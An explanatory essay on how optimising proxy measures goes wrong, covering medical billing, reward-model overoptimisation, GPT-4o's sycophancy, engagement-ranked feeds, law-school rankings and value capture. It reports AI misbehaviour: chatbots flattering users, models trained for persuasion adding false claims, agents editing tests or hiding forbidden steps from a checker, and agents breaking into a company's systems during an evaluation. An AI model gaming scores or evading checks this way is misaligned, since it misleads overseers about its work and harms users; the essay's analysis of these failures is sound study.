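In medical billing, a higher score can come from gaming or from better records. American insurers often pay a hospital more for treating sicker patients, and they judge how sick a patient is partly from the diagnoses in her records. A doctor in a hurry may not write down every diagnosis. Software that drafts the notes from a recording of the consultation can include more diagnoses without taking more of the doctor's time.

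Suppose an insurer pays $10,000 for treating pneumonia and $12,000 if the patient also has kidney disease. If doctors record kidney disease in 20% of these patients, the average bill is $10,400. If new software raises the share to 40%, the average bill rises to $10,800, even though the patients and their treatment are the same.

If the additional diagnoses are all correct, the records have become more accurate, and the next doctor is less likely to prescribe a drug that damages the patient's kidneys. The insurer still pays nearly 4% more for the same care, because it set its prices when doctors were leaving diagnoses out. But the software may have suggested kidney disease from one borderline blood test, and a busy doctor may have approved the note without thinking about it. In that case the hospital is gaming the payment system, even if nobody there intended to.

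A rise in billed severity after a hospital adopts AI is not evidence of either fraud or better records, because the bills look the same in both cases. A fair test would give the software to a randomly chosen group of doctors and compare them with the rest. Independent clinicians would check both groups' diagnoses against test results and treatment, without knowing which notes the software had drafted. They would also need to look for diagnoses missing from the notes, because otherwise the doctors who wrote the least would seem the most accurate.

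## AI systems trained to maximise a measure

An AI system trained to raise a score can learn to game it without anyone deciding that it should, whereas an engineer whose company counts his pull requests can decide whether to game the count. The system produces many responses, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. After enough rounds, the system does whatever scores highly, including things its developers never thought of.

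Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 10% of its answers. Users approve of 70% of the flattering answers and 60% of the plain ones, and each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its approval rate. After one round, the share of flattering answers is still under 12%. After 15 rounds it is 53%, and after 30 rounds it is 92%. Overall approval has risen only from 61% to 69%. Users' mild preference for flattery has led the chatbot to flatter them almost constantly, although nobody at the company wanted it to.

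Maier and colleagues point out that every model only approximates its objective, because its capacity, data and training time are limited. For example, a model trained to recognise insects in photographs may learn to rely on the leaves behind them, and then fail when an insect sits on an unusual background. This can happen even if the developers labelled every photograph correctly.

### Proxy reward and "gold" reward

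To train a chatbot, developers ask people to compare some pairs of its answers, and train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. This reward model scores the chatbot's answers during training as a proxy for human judgement, because people can't judge every answer themselves.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimises too strongly against such a proxy. Checking every stage against human opinion would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to pick the better answer in each of many pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those choices to serve as proxies. They then optimised against a proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

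They optimised in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot itself, as in the flattery example. Best-of-n leaves the chatbot unchanged but has it write n answers to each question and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold reward rose and then fell, much like the value of the school that moved its hours into test practice.

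For best-of-n, this formula fitted the results:

gold reward = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the chatbot would otherwise have written. The coefficient α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β measures how quickly the proxy stops being useful. The gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets, which makes the decline more gradual.

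Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. Its success on the new data is better evidence than a close fit to the data used to choose it. But the test was less demanding than the range of n suggests, because multiplying n by 60 increases d by only about 30%.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons both led to higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did hardly better than guessing. Penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, a common precaution, worked no better in these experiments than stopping the training early. The larger chatbot did not overoptimise more than the smaller one, which is mildly reassuring, though the experiment compared only two sizes.

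Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy learns to give them higher scores, even when they are far too long. In other experiments, they had seen chatbots give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger models.

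The decline in gold reward happened in a test and did not harm society, because no user saw the bad answers. The experiment also treats the gold reward as correct by definition, so it leaves out the way people can prefer an answer that only looks right. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

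### What later work changed

Researchers have since found ways to reduce overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining several reward models helps, presumably because an answer that exploits one model's mistake often won't score well on the others. Developers can also collect new human comparisons during training and build a new reward model from them. Gao and colleagues calculated that doing this in k rounds would add βd · log k to the final gold reward if their formula held in every round, but they did not test this prediction.

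Removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites research that found the same rise and fall when developers trained a chatbot directly on people's comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and for each proxy they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach. The gain over the original model grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. A developer who optimises more than the data can support gets no further benefit and may make the model worse.

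Each additional comparison clearly helps less than the one before, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues used a large model in place of people, so nobody knows yet how well the rule describes human preferences.

Developers who have no gold reward can pay people to compare answers from successive stages of training, and stop training when people no longer prefer the newer answers. That would catch the overlong answers, but not a chatbot that gets worse in a way people like.

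### Chatbots that flatter

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a new version of its GPT-4o model that had this problem. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring answers to the quirks of the people who judge them instead of improving the answers.

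OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. For this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the ratings, together with several other changes that had each looked like an improvement, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

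OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. However, such trials rely partly on the same thumbs ratings, so this one was unlikely to reveal the flaws in those ratings. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. This account comes from the company itself, which calls its explanation an early assessment, but it is credible because it is embarrassing to the company. The flaw also affected a product people were using, rather than appearing only in a test.

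The amount of harm the update did is unknown, and OpenAI did not report how many people were harmed, if any. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a hypothetical one in 100,000 of them had made a seriously bad decision because of the flattery, that would be 5,000 people. Many users were presumably also getting help they valued, since a flattering chatbot can still do useful tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

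### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies rarely know which posts their users value, but they can record what people click on and how long they look at it. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes. Engagement is an ambiguous measure of value, because people also linger on posts that infuriate them.

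Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what this ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets, shown in random order.

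The baseline of followed accounts matters because an angry feed may only mean that someone has chosen to follow angry people. For example, Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, though many people had earlier suspected YouTube's recommendations.

The tweets Twitter's algorithm selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the baseline tweets, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents. After reading them, readers felt angrier, though also a little happier, and somewhat worse about the other political side.

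Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they preferred the baseline's political tweets, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what users wanted overall but a poor one for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so a company that looked only at time spent would have missed the problem with political tweets.

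Asking users what they want is not a complete solution either. Milli and colleagues built each user a feed of the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It contained about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents as Twitter's did. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. This is promising, but a real platform would have to choose from far more than 20 tweets, and most users never fill in such a survey.

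The study recorded how people felt just after reading each tweet, so it does not show that Twitter divided the country. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Guess and colleagues studied the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on how hostile people felt towards the other party.

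That null result counts against large, quick effects on individual users, but it can't rule out harm that affects all users at once. Suppose engagement ranking leads politicians to write angrier posts. A user with a chronological feed will see those posts too, so comparing her with a user whose feed is ranked by engagement would miss much of the damage. The same limitation applies to the baseline in Milli and colleagues' study. There is fairly good evidence that the ranking showed people political content they did not want, but much weaker evidence that it harmed society.

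### Competing for customers, votes and attention

A company could also train a model directly on whether its messages persuade people. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* on two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, each chose the one they preferred.

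El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the winning messages. The table gives the results for a version of the training in which the models also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made the messages no more persuasive. Another AI model checked each message for false claims against the original product description, biography or news article.

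| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

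In one sales pitch, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, a trained model wrote that 80 people had died, although the article had reported at least 78 deaths. El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful, but this did not prevent these claims.

The percentages that El and Zou emphasise make the effect look larger and more consistent than it was. They report a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which means about three more false posts in every hundred. They also pair a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. Qwen's vote share rose by only 2.4 percentage points under the training that produced the 22.3% rise. Llama's social media posts became both more persuasive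 and more accurate.

The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described by age, income and similar facts instead of a short biography. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language again became more common, but election disinformation did not increase on average, and disinformation on social media fell in three cases out of four. It is debatable whether populist language is a harm, and El and Zou accept that it can reflect genuine public feeling.

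The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so they could not find out that one was false. A real customer can read reviews, return the watch case and avoid the seller in future. El and Zou acknowledge that real people may punish invented claims, which could reduce the problem.

Part of the result was also checked with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original ones in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This is close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasion seems to be real, at least for one model and one task. But nobody bought anything, and the check did not test whether the false claims made the pitches more persuasive. Some of the improvement may have come from clearer writing, which also helps customers.

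The experiment is good evidence that training on an audience's choices can increase deception. But El and Zou did not compare the models with human copywriters, so it doesn't show that society would be more deceived than it is now. Some companies already restrict such training. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election messages, but they found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

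### Agents that cheat

An AI agent takes many steps to complete a task, so it has more opportunities for reward hacking than a chatbot that only writes answers. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program and gives it a point if the program passes an automated test. The agent can fix the fault, or it can edit the test so that the broken program passes. Training will reinforce both if the scoring doesn't distinguish between them.

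Cheating also makes it hard to measure what agents can do. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluator leaves out those 20 tasks, the rate is 62.5%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, faced this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. For someone who works 40 hours a week, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half of work and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks.

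METR's result shows a flaw in a test, not harm to society, but such estimates could badly mislead anyone who uses them to decide what precautions a model needs. Tests can also cause harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

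## Whether bad measures get corrected in time

A bad measure does much less harm if someone fixes it quickly. Suppose people take four years to learn to game a new target, and officials then take two years to notice and fix the problem. The target works two thirds of the time. If AI lets people game it in one year while the fix still takes two, the target works only a third of the time. But if AI also cuts the fix to six months, the share returns to two thirds. So whether AI speeds up gaming more than fixing matters more than how fast both happen.

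### The proxy treadmill

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, paid people for dead rats. As John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) recount in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began paying for tails instead. Soon live rats without tails were running around the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the money. When the officials ended the scheme, people released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

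John and colleagues call this kind of cycle of gaming and repair the "proxy treadmill", a term McCoy and Haig introduced in work on pregnancy. Mothers' bodies used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce a mimic of it, mothers' bodies came to require more, and embryos now produce enormous amounts. None of this required intent, since embryos that produced more of the hormone were more likely to survive.

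Something similar seems to have happened with school grades. As grades rise, universities ask for higher ones, and then start considering extracurricular activities, which applicants can also take up for show. The measures become more demanding and complicated, but not necessarily more informative.

An institution that tries to stop inflating a measure while its competitors continue may put itself at a disadvantage. When Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually abandoned the policy.

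According to John and colleagues, a proxy comes under pressure whenever people's rewards depend on it and they can raise it in many ways without serving the goal. They expect more trouble in more complex systems, which offer more ways to do this, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested the idea.

Pressure doesn't always ruin a proxy. Some are so closely tied to the goal that they are hard to fake. Others stay informative even as they inflate. If every pupil's mark rises by ten points, for example, a university can still tell who did best.

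Competition can also force a company to correct a bad measure. In an example from John and colleagues, a company's sales department rewards staff for the number of phone calls they make, so they keep their calls short and sell less. If profits fall far enough, either the managers change the measure or the company goes bankrupt. This pressure protects companies from measures that lose them money, but it doesn't protect their neighbours when a measure leads a company to profit by polluting a river.

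### Competing for a score

In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Braganza (2022) simulated workers who compete on an imperfect score. In each round, the workers decide how hard to work. Some of those with low scores lose their jobs, and newcomers replace them, copying a high scorer's methods with small random changes. Scientists spread their methods similarly when they train students.

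A worker's effort is e, and the angle θ describes how she works. She then produces

score = e · cos θ

contribution to the goal = e · cos(γ − θ)

The angle γ describes how badly the score captures the goal. At 0° it captures the goal perfectly. At 90°, working only for the score does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it harms it. Braganza mostly used 45°.

Suppose two equally talented scientists each need a score of 10 to keep their jobs. One works purely for the score (θ = 0°), so she needs an effort of 10 and contributes 7.1 to the goal. The other works purely for the goal (θ = 45°), so he needs an effort of 14.1 and contributes 14.1. The model assumes that the burden of effort rises with its square, so keeping his job is twice as burdensome for him as keeping hers is for her. He is therefore more likely to give up or lose his job, and if he does, fewer newcomers learn his methods.

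In an earlier model by Smaldino and McElreath, nobody cared about the goal, and everyone ended up working purely for the score. In Braganza's model, workers also cared about the goal, and the drift toward working for the score stopped partway. Workers who contributed very little to the goal found the job too unrewarding to compete hard, even though they could reach a given score with less effort. Fiercer competition sped up the drift, but how far it went depended mainly on the quality of the score and how much workers cared about the goal.

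Some competition was useful in the simulation because it made people work harder and kept the more talented ones in their jobs. After 100 rounds, results on the goal were best when about 60% of workers fell below the safe score. After 10,000 rounds, in a version where workers also cared about the goal, the best figure was only about 20%. Real employers shouldn't rely on these numbers. When Braganza changed both how workers value success and how the model selects them, a middling level of competition was no longer best, but caring about the goal still limited the drift. The finding about caring is therefore more reliable, though it also comes only from a simulation.

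If this holds in real institutions, replacing staff with AI could remove one of the checks on bad measures. A nurse who thinks a target is stupid may quietly ignore it when a patient needs her. Clarke points out that human institutions have common sense and checks and balances, and that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals may lack them. But an AI system that followed a hospital's real aims more faithfully than a tired manager does would strengthen the check on bad measures.

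Braganza is more worried about whole systems, such as academia or the market, than about single companies. A company with useless measures may go bankrupt, but nothing comparable removes an academic system that rewards the wrong papers. Measures can still be corrected without the threat of bankruptcy, as when the English government moved the start of the official hospital wait back to the family doctor's referral.

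### Dantzig's vinegar

Optimists can point to bad objectives that people noticed immediately. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for finding the best option under a set of constraints. He later used it on an early IBM computer to plan his diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever was in the plan. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

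Perhaps people usually try a new tool on everything, soon notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. Computers spread through offices and armies after 1950, but people kept caring about love and justice even though a machine couldn't calculate them.

However, Dantzig's program only gave advice, which he could check before anyone followed it. A system that chooses posts for millions of users acts before a person has looked at its choices. Its mistakes may also be harder to spot than 500 gallons of vinegar, like a diet with slightly too much salt that a person could follow for years.

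Another reply is that Christiano's scenario concerns a world in which AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90% of it, which has never happened. This is true, but it weakens the argument on both sides, because if we can't infer from history that people would correct such a world, we also can't infer that they would fail to.

Sceptics also doubt that ease of measurement will decide where AI helps. Machine learning has had other weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data and being poor at working out causes. A country's GDP is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred past figures to learn from. AI might therefore advance fields with plenty of data, whether or not their goals are easy to measure. One defender of the scenario replied that he expected AI to overcome these other weaknesses eventually and to learn to do what people mean rather than what they measure, but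 he thought it was most likely to fail at the second. It is far from obvious that this weakness will last longest. Chatbots can already make a letter kinder, although nobody has a formula for kindness, but their developers still train them partly on scores that stand in for such qualities.

In 2019, a sceptic could add that machine learning was already widespread and nothing like Christiano's scenario had appeared. People who disagreed pointed to biased algorithms, since fairness is hard to measure, and to social media. Clarke cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that feeds make people's views more extreme because extreme people's clicks are easier to predict. That was weak evidence then, and later experiments on Facebook and Instagram did not find the large, quick effects one might have expected.

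The sceptic's argument is weaker today. ChatGPT's flattery reached real users, Twitter's ranking showed people political posts they didn't want, and cover letters on a large job site stopped predicting good work. These cases are good evidence that AI can spoil measures outside the laboratory. They are much weaker evidence that people will fail to repair those measures, since OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model within days and none of the cases shows an institution that has become unable to correct its mistakes.

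### YouTube and Chinese air

YouTube once recommended videos largely according to how likely people were to click on them. This rewarded misleading titles and pictures, because a click counted even if the viewer left after five seconds. In 2012 the company shifted its emphasis from clicks to how long people watched, and later added surveys asking viewers what they thought of the videos.

Watch time is a better proxy than clicks, since a misleading title adds little watch time if viewers leave at once. But a creator can stretch 10 minutes of material to 20, and people may watch for hours without being glad they did. Surveys help detect this, although most viewers don't answer them. YouTube had a commercial reason to make these changes, because disappointed viewers may go elsewhere. It has less reason to repair a measure that harms people who never use the site.

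China's central government judged local officials partly by air quality, and the officials had some control over the figures. Greenstone and colleagues found that reported particulate pollution rose sharply as soon as automatic monitors replaced the old system. The air itself is unlikely to have become much dirtier at the same moment, so the old figures had probably been too low.

The repair succeeded, but anyone who looked only at the pollution figures would have concluded that the air had got worse. A politician who must present the new number to voters or superiors may prefer to keep the old one. Goodhart described this incentive when he said that authorities may ignore manipulation.

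Automatic monitors also allow other kinds of gaming. An official who can't falsify a reading can still clean up only the area around the monitor, as officials did along China's rivers, and a factory can wait for rain before releasing its waste.

### Remedies and ways around them

One common remedy is to use several measures. If a school's rating depends on reading scores, attendance and what former pupils are doing five years later, drilling for the reading test is no longer enough. But teachers will still favour whichever measure is easiest to raise, and anything unmeasured may suffer more than before. Each new measure also takes time to collect, so a nurse who has to fill in 12 forms has less time for her patients.

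Audits make it riskier to falsify records, but they do little against a hospital that delays the decision to operate. Staff can also focus on producing the paperwork auditors like to see. An auditor that the hospital chooses and pays has a reason not to look too closely.

Unannounced checks are harder to prepare for, but if they are rare, the penalties need to be heavy. If falsifying one month's figures saves a manager £10,000 and inspectors check one month in 20, the fine has to exceed £200,000 for cheating to lose money on average. The checks can also fail if a friend in the inspector's office warns the manager. Even without a warning, good behaviour may end soon after the visit, as with the Chinese factories that released waste in the rain.

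An experienced inspector can notice things that nobody thought to count, such as frightened patients or a water jug out of reach. But she may be prejudiced, or favour a charming head teacher over a competent one. Staff can learn what impresses her, and an unfair judgement is harder to prove than a false figure.

Officials can also attach smaller rewards to the measure, which reduces the temptation to cheat but also the pressure to improve. Hospital waits fell more in England than in Wales partly because English managers could lose their jobs over long waits. These remedies have different weaknesses, so hospitals would find it harder to cheat an audit, a surprise visit and a patient survey together than any one of them.

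### What AI can repair

AI makes it easier to measure things that once required a person's attention. If a health service receives 100,000 letters from patients and each takes three minutes to read, reading them all takes 5,000 hours, or nearly a year's work for three full-time staff, so officials may rely on a tick-box survey instead. A language model could read every letter and pick out specific problems, such as delays before patients joined a waiting list. Similar systems could search satellite images for felled trees or compare a hospital's bills with its test results.

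However, the model's assessment is itself a proxy. Once a hospital's funding depends on it, staff can suggest to patients what to write, or use AI to write letters that score well. The assessment might then stop being informative, as happened with the cover letters that Galdin and Silbert studied. A language model's scores for those letters predicted good work only until applicants had language models too.

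Using one AI assessor everywhere adds another risk, because a trick that fools it at one hospital will probably work at others. Human inspectors differ, so a trick that fools one may fail with the next. Officials can use several models, but these may share many of the same mistakes.

The best direct test of whether AI can repair faults used faults in AI models themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing training methods, trying each for about half an hour and checking the scores.

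The scores were proxies that the agents could game, so the researchers used three to five tests for each problem and took the geometric mean of the improvements. This kept agents from doing well by neglecting one test. With two tests, the geometric mean is the square root of the two improvements multiplied together. A method that closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on one test and 0% on the other has an ordinary average of 45%, but a geometric mean of zero. A method that closes 40% on both gets 40% either way.

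Chen and colleagues also kept one test secret, rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and had another copy of Claude check the code for forbidden shortcuts. For all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the secret test. The improvements also mostly appeared in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise, which is good evidence for using several tests.

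Even a secret test can become less reliable with use. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so it was no longer an independent check on the ones they chose. They relied on the simulated conversations as the independent check instead.

The researchers still detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, while others built training data that imitated the test or hid a forbidden step from the checker. The true rate may be higher, because the figure covers only the cheating they found. The same model wrote and approved the code, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles.

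The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems that had human ideas to compare. The comparison favored the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The difference in cost matters more for the race. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

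All ten problems already had public tests, so somebody had noticed them and worked out how to measure them. In many institutions, those steps take the longest. Suppose officials spend 18 months of their two-year delay noticing the gaming and agreeing that it is a problem. An AI system that then fixed the target instantly would save only six months. If people now need only a year to find a way around the target, that would raise the share of time it works from 33% to 40%.

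### Seeing what went wrong

People notice a bad measure sooner if they can find out how it affects decisions. This is harder with a ranking algorithm, which can't be interviewed the way staff can. Clarke argued that human institutions are easier to inspect than machine learning systems, and gave the example of the police system CompStat. According to a podcast Clarke cites, New York's records one year showed an 80% fall in crime, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%.

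Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that machine learning systems are much easier to inspect than people. He thought an institution need not become harder to understand if AI replaces its people one at a time. He accepted that a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution, but he expected this to happen only after the best chance to prevent a disaster had passed.

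Another commenter, Ofer, objected that even replacing one person can make decisions more obscure. We can ask a newspaper editor why she put a story on the front page, and ask her colleagues whether they believe her. It is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a particular post.

Clarke conceded that Christiano's scenario looks more like AI replacing people than replacing institutions, but doubted that the institutions would keep their current structure. A human firm has junior jobs partly so that people can learn and earn trust, whereas an AI "chief executive" could copy itself into the intern's job. Competition might then favour arrangements that outsiders can't understand. Shah agreed that this was possible. He still expected AI organisations to consist of separate parts that communicate in ordinary language, but said his argument for this was not particularly strong.

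Shah and Ofer are talking about different kinds of inspection. An editor can explain her decisions, though she may lie or not know her real reasons. An AI system's explanation may also be wrong, but we can run the system again under controlled conditions. A bank could give it the same 1,000 loan applications twice, changing only the applicants' names, and count how many decisions change. This wouldn't work with a loan officer who remembers the first batch. Such tests can speed up repairs only if someone who wants to find the fault has access to the system, and the company that profits from the system may not grant that access.

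## How measures change what people value

Somebody has to care about a goal to notice that a measure no longer serves it. Suppose the parent who pays her son a pound per book gradually comes to think that being a good reader means having finished a lot of books. He races through forty picture books over the summer, and she is delighted. The count is as poor a guide to his reading as before, but she no longer sees anything to fix, so she won't think to pay him in a cleverer way or check whether he understood the stories.

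### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for when a simplified version of a person's or group's values, often a number, comes to dominate their decisions in some part of life (*Value Capture*, 2024). They start with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer them the simplified version, and they adopt it without adapting it to their own circumstances. His first example is a couple who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on a long European holiday with a relative of his. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily targets.

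People can use a proxy without value capture if they keep judging it by what they want it for. Somebody who wants to feel less stiff can aim for 8,000 steps a day, ask herself after three months whether she feels better, and change the plan if she doesn't. Capture can be hard to notice because people often still describe their values in the same words. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet look up the citations when she wonders whether her last article was any good.

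Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) draws on his own experience, recounted in 99% Invisible's podcast episode about the book, also called *The Score*. Nobody told him to care about the ranking of philosophy journals, but his colleagues talked as if climbing it was what success meant. He came to assume so too, and grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession. The book also distinguishes a goal from a purpose, in a passage about fly-fishing that appears in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026). The angler's goal is to catch fish, though a net would catch more. Fly-fishing makes him look closely at the river, and its purpose is what he starts to notice there, such as which insects come out at which time of day.

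Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong, or that it always happens against people's will. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want it to motivate them, and it seems to work. He objects that values taken from an institution tend to fit badly with the individuals who adopt them. A large institution needs measures that strangers can apply in the same way everywhere and then add up, so it leaves out whatever depends on knowing a particular person or place. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. Then he started looking for elegant routes and climbing them with as much control as he could, and his trips left him happy and rested. Someone who cares only about the scale can't make that correction, because the second kind of climbing may look like a lack of progress on it.

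This argument works best for activities that are mostly the person's own business. A teacher who finds slow readers boring might adapt her values to that experience, spend her time on the quick ones, and be happier. But when other people bear the consequences, how the work feels to the person doing it isn't a sufficient guide.

### Law-school rankings

Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the ranking of American law schools by the magazine U.S. News & World Report. They had been gathering qualitative evidence about rankings since 2003, according to the Obermann Center (2013), a research centre where Sauder was a fellow. For their book *Engines of Anxiety*, they also studied online discussions among law school applicants.

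As Nguyen summarises the book, law schools used to have different missions. Some focused on academic research, some on corporate law, and others on helping local people who had few lawyers to turn to. Applicants visited schools, read about them and asked around, which made many of them think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants chose mainly by rank. The ranking formula gives the most weight to new students' grades and admission test scores and to graduates' employment rate. A school that pursued a mission outside the formula usually dropped in the ranking, then lost donations and applicants. Most schools therefore gave up their original missions and reorganised their admissions and teaching around the ranking.

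ScienceGuide's *Hoe werken internationale rankings nu echt?* describes an article in which Espeland and Sauder identify two mechanisms behind such changes. One is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. A school with an excellent legal clinic for tenants and a school with a famous tax department become number 48 and number 45. The other is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose these two schools are equally good and differ in rank only because of a fluke in one year's figures. The applicants with the best grades choose number 45, so it has stronger students the next year and the ranking seems to have been right.

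Because one school can rise only if another falls, every school has to keep up with the rest. *Rating the Rankings* (2009), an article about the same research as *Engines of Anxiety*, describes schools spending heavily to improve their numbers, whether or not it improved anyone's education. Schools also gamed the figures. GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) reports that U.S. News and the American Bar Association tightened the rules for counting graduates' employment, so a job in a beauty salon no longer counts the same as one at a law firm. Sauder said this didn't seem to scare law-school officials, and called it "a continual game".

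Much of this is an ordinary response to incentives. A dean may despise the ranking and still try to raise her school's place in it because her budget depends on it, and Nguyen accepts that this may explain what the schools did. He sees value capture in the applicants, because most of them seemed to Espeland and Sauder to care about rank for its own sake. That is hard to establish because employers look at rank too, so an applicant who wants a good job may write the same things online as one who just wants to get into the "best" school. People who discuss rankings online probably care about them more than other applicants do. A better test would be to follow applicants who plan to work where no employer cares about rank. If they still chose a school ranked five places higher over one that suited them better, job prospects wouldn't explain the choice.

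The Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, comes closer to such a test. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who found that its committee published the ranking with a long report and warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became keen to climb the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. Some ministers may only have wanted a good headline, but that would still mean voters or journalists had accepted the number.

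### What shared measures are good for

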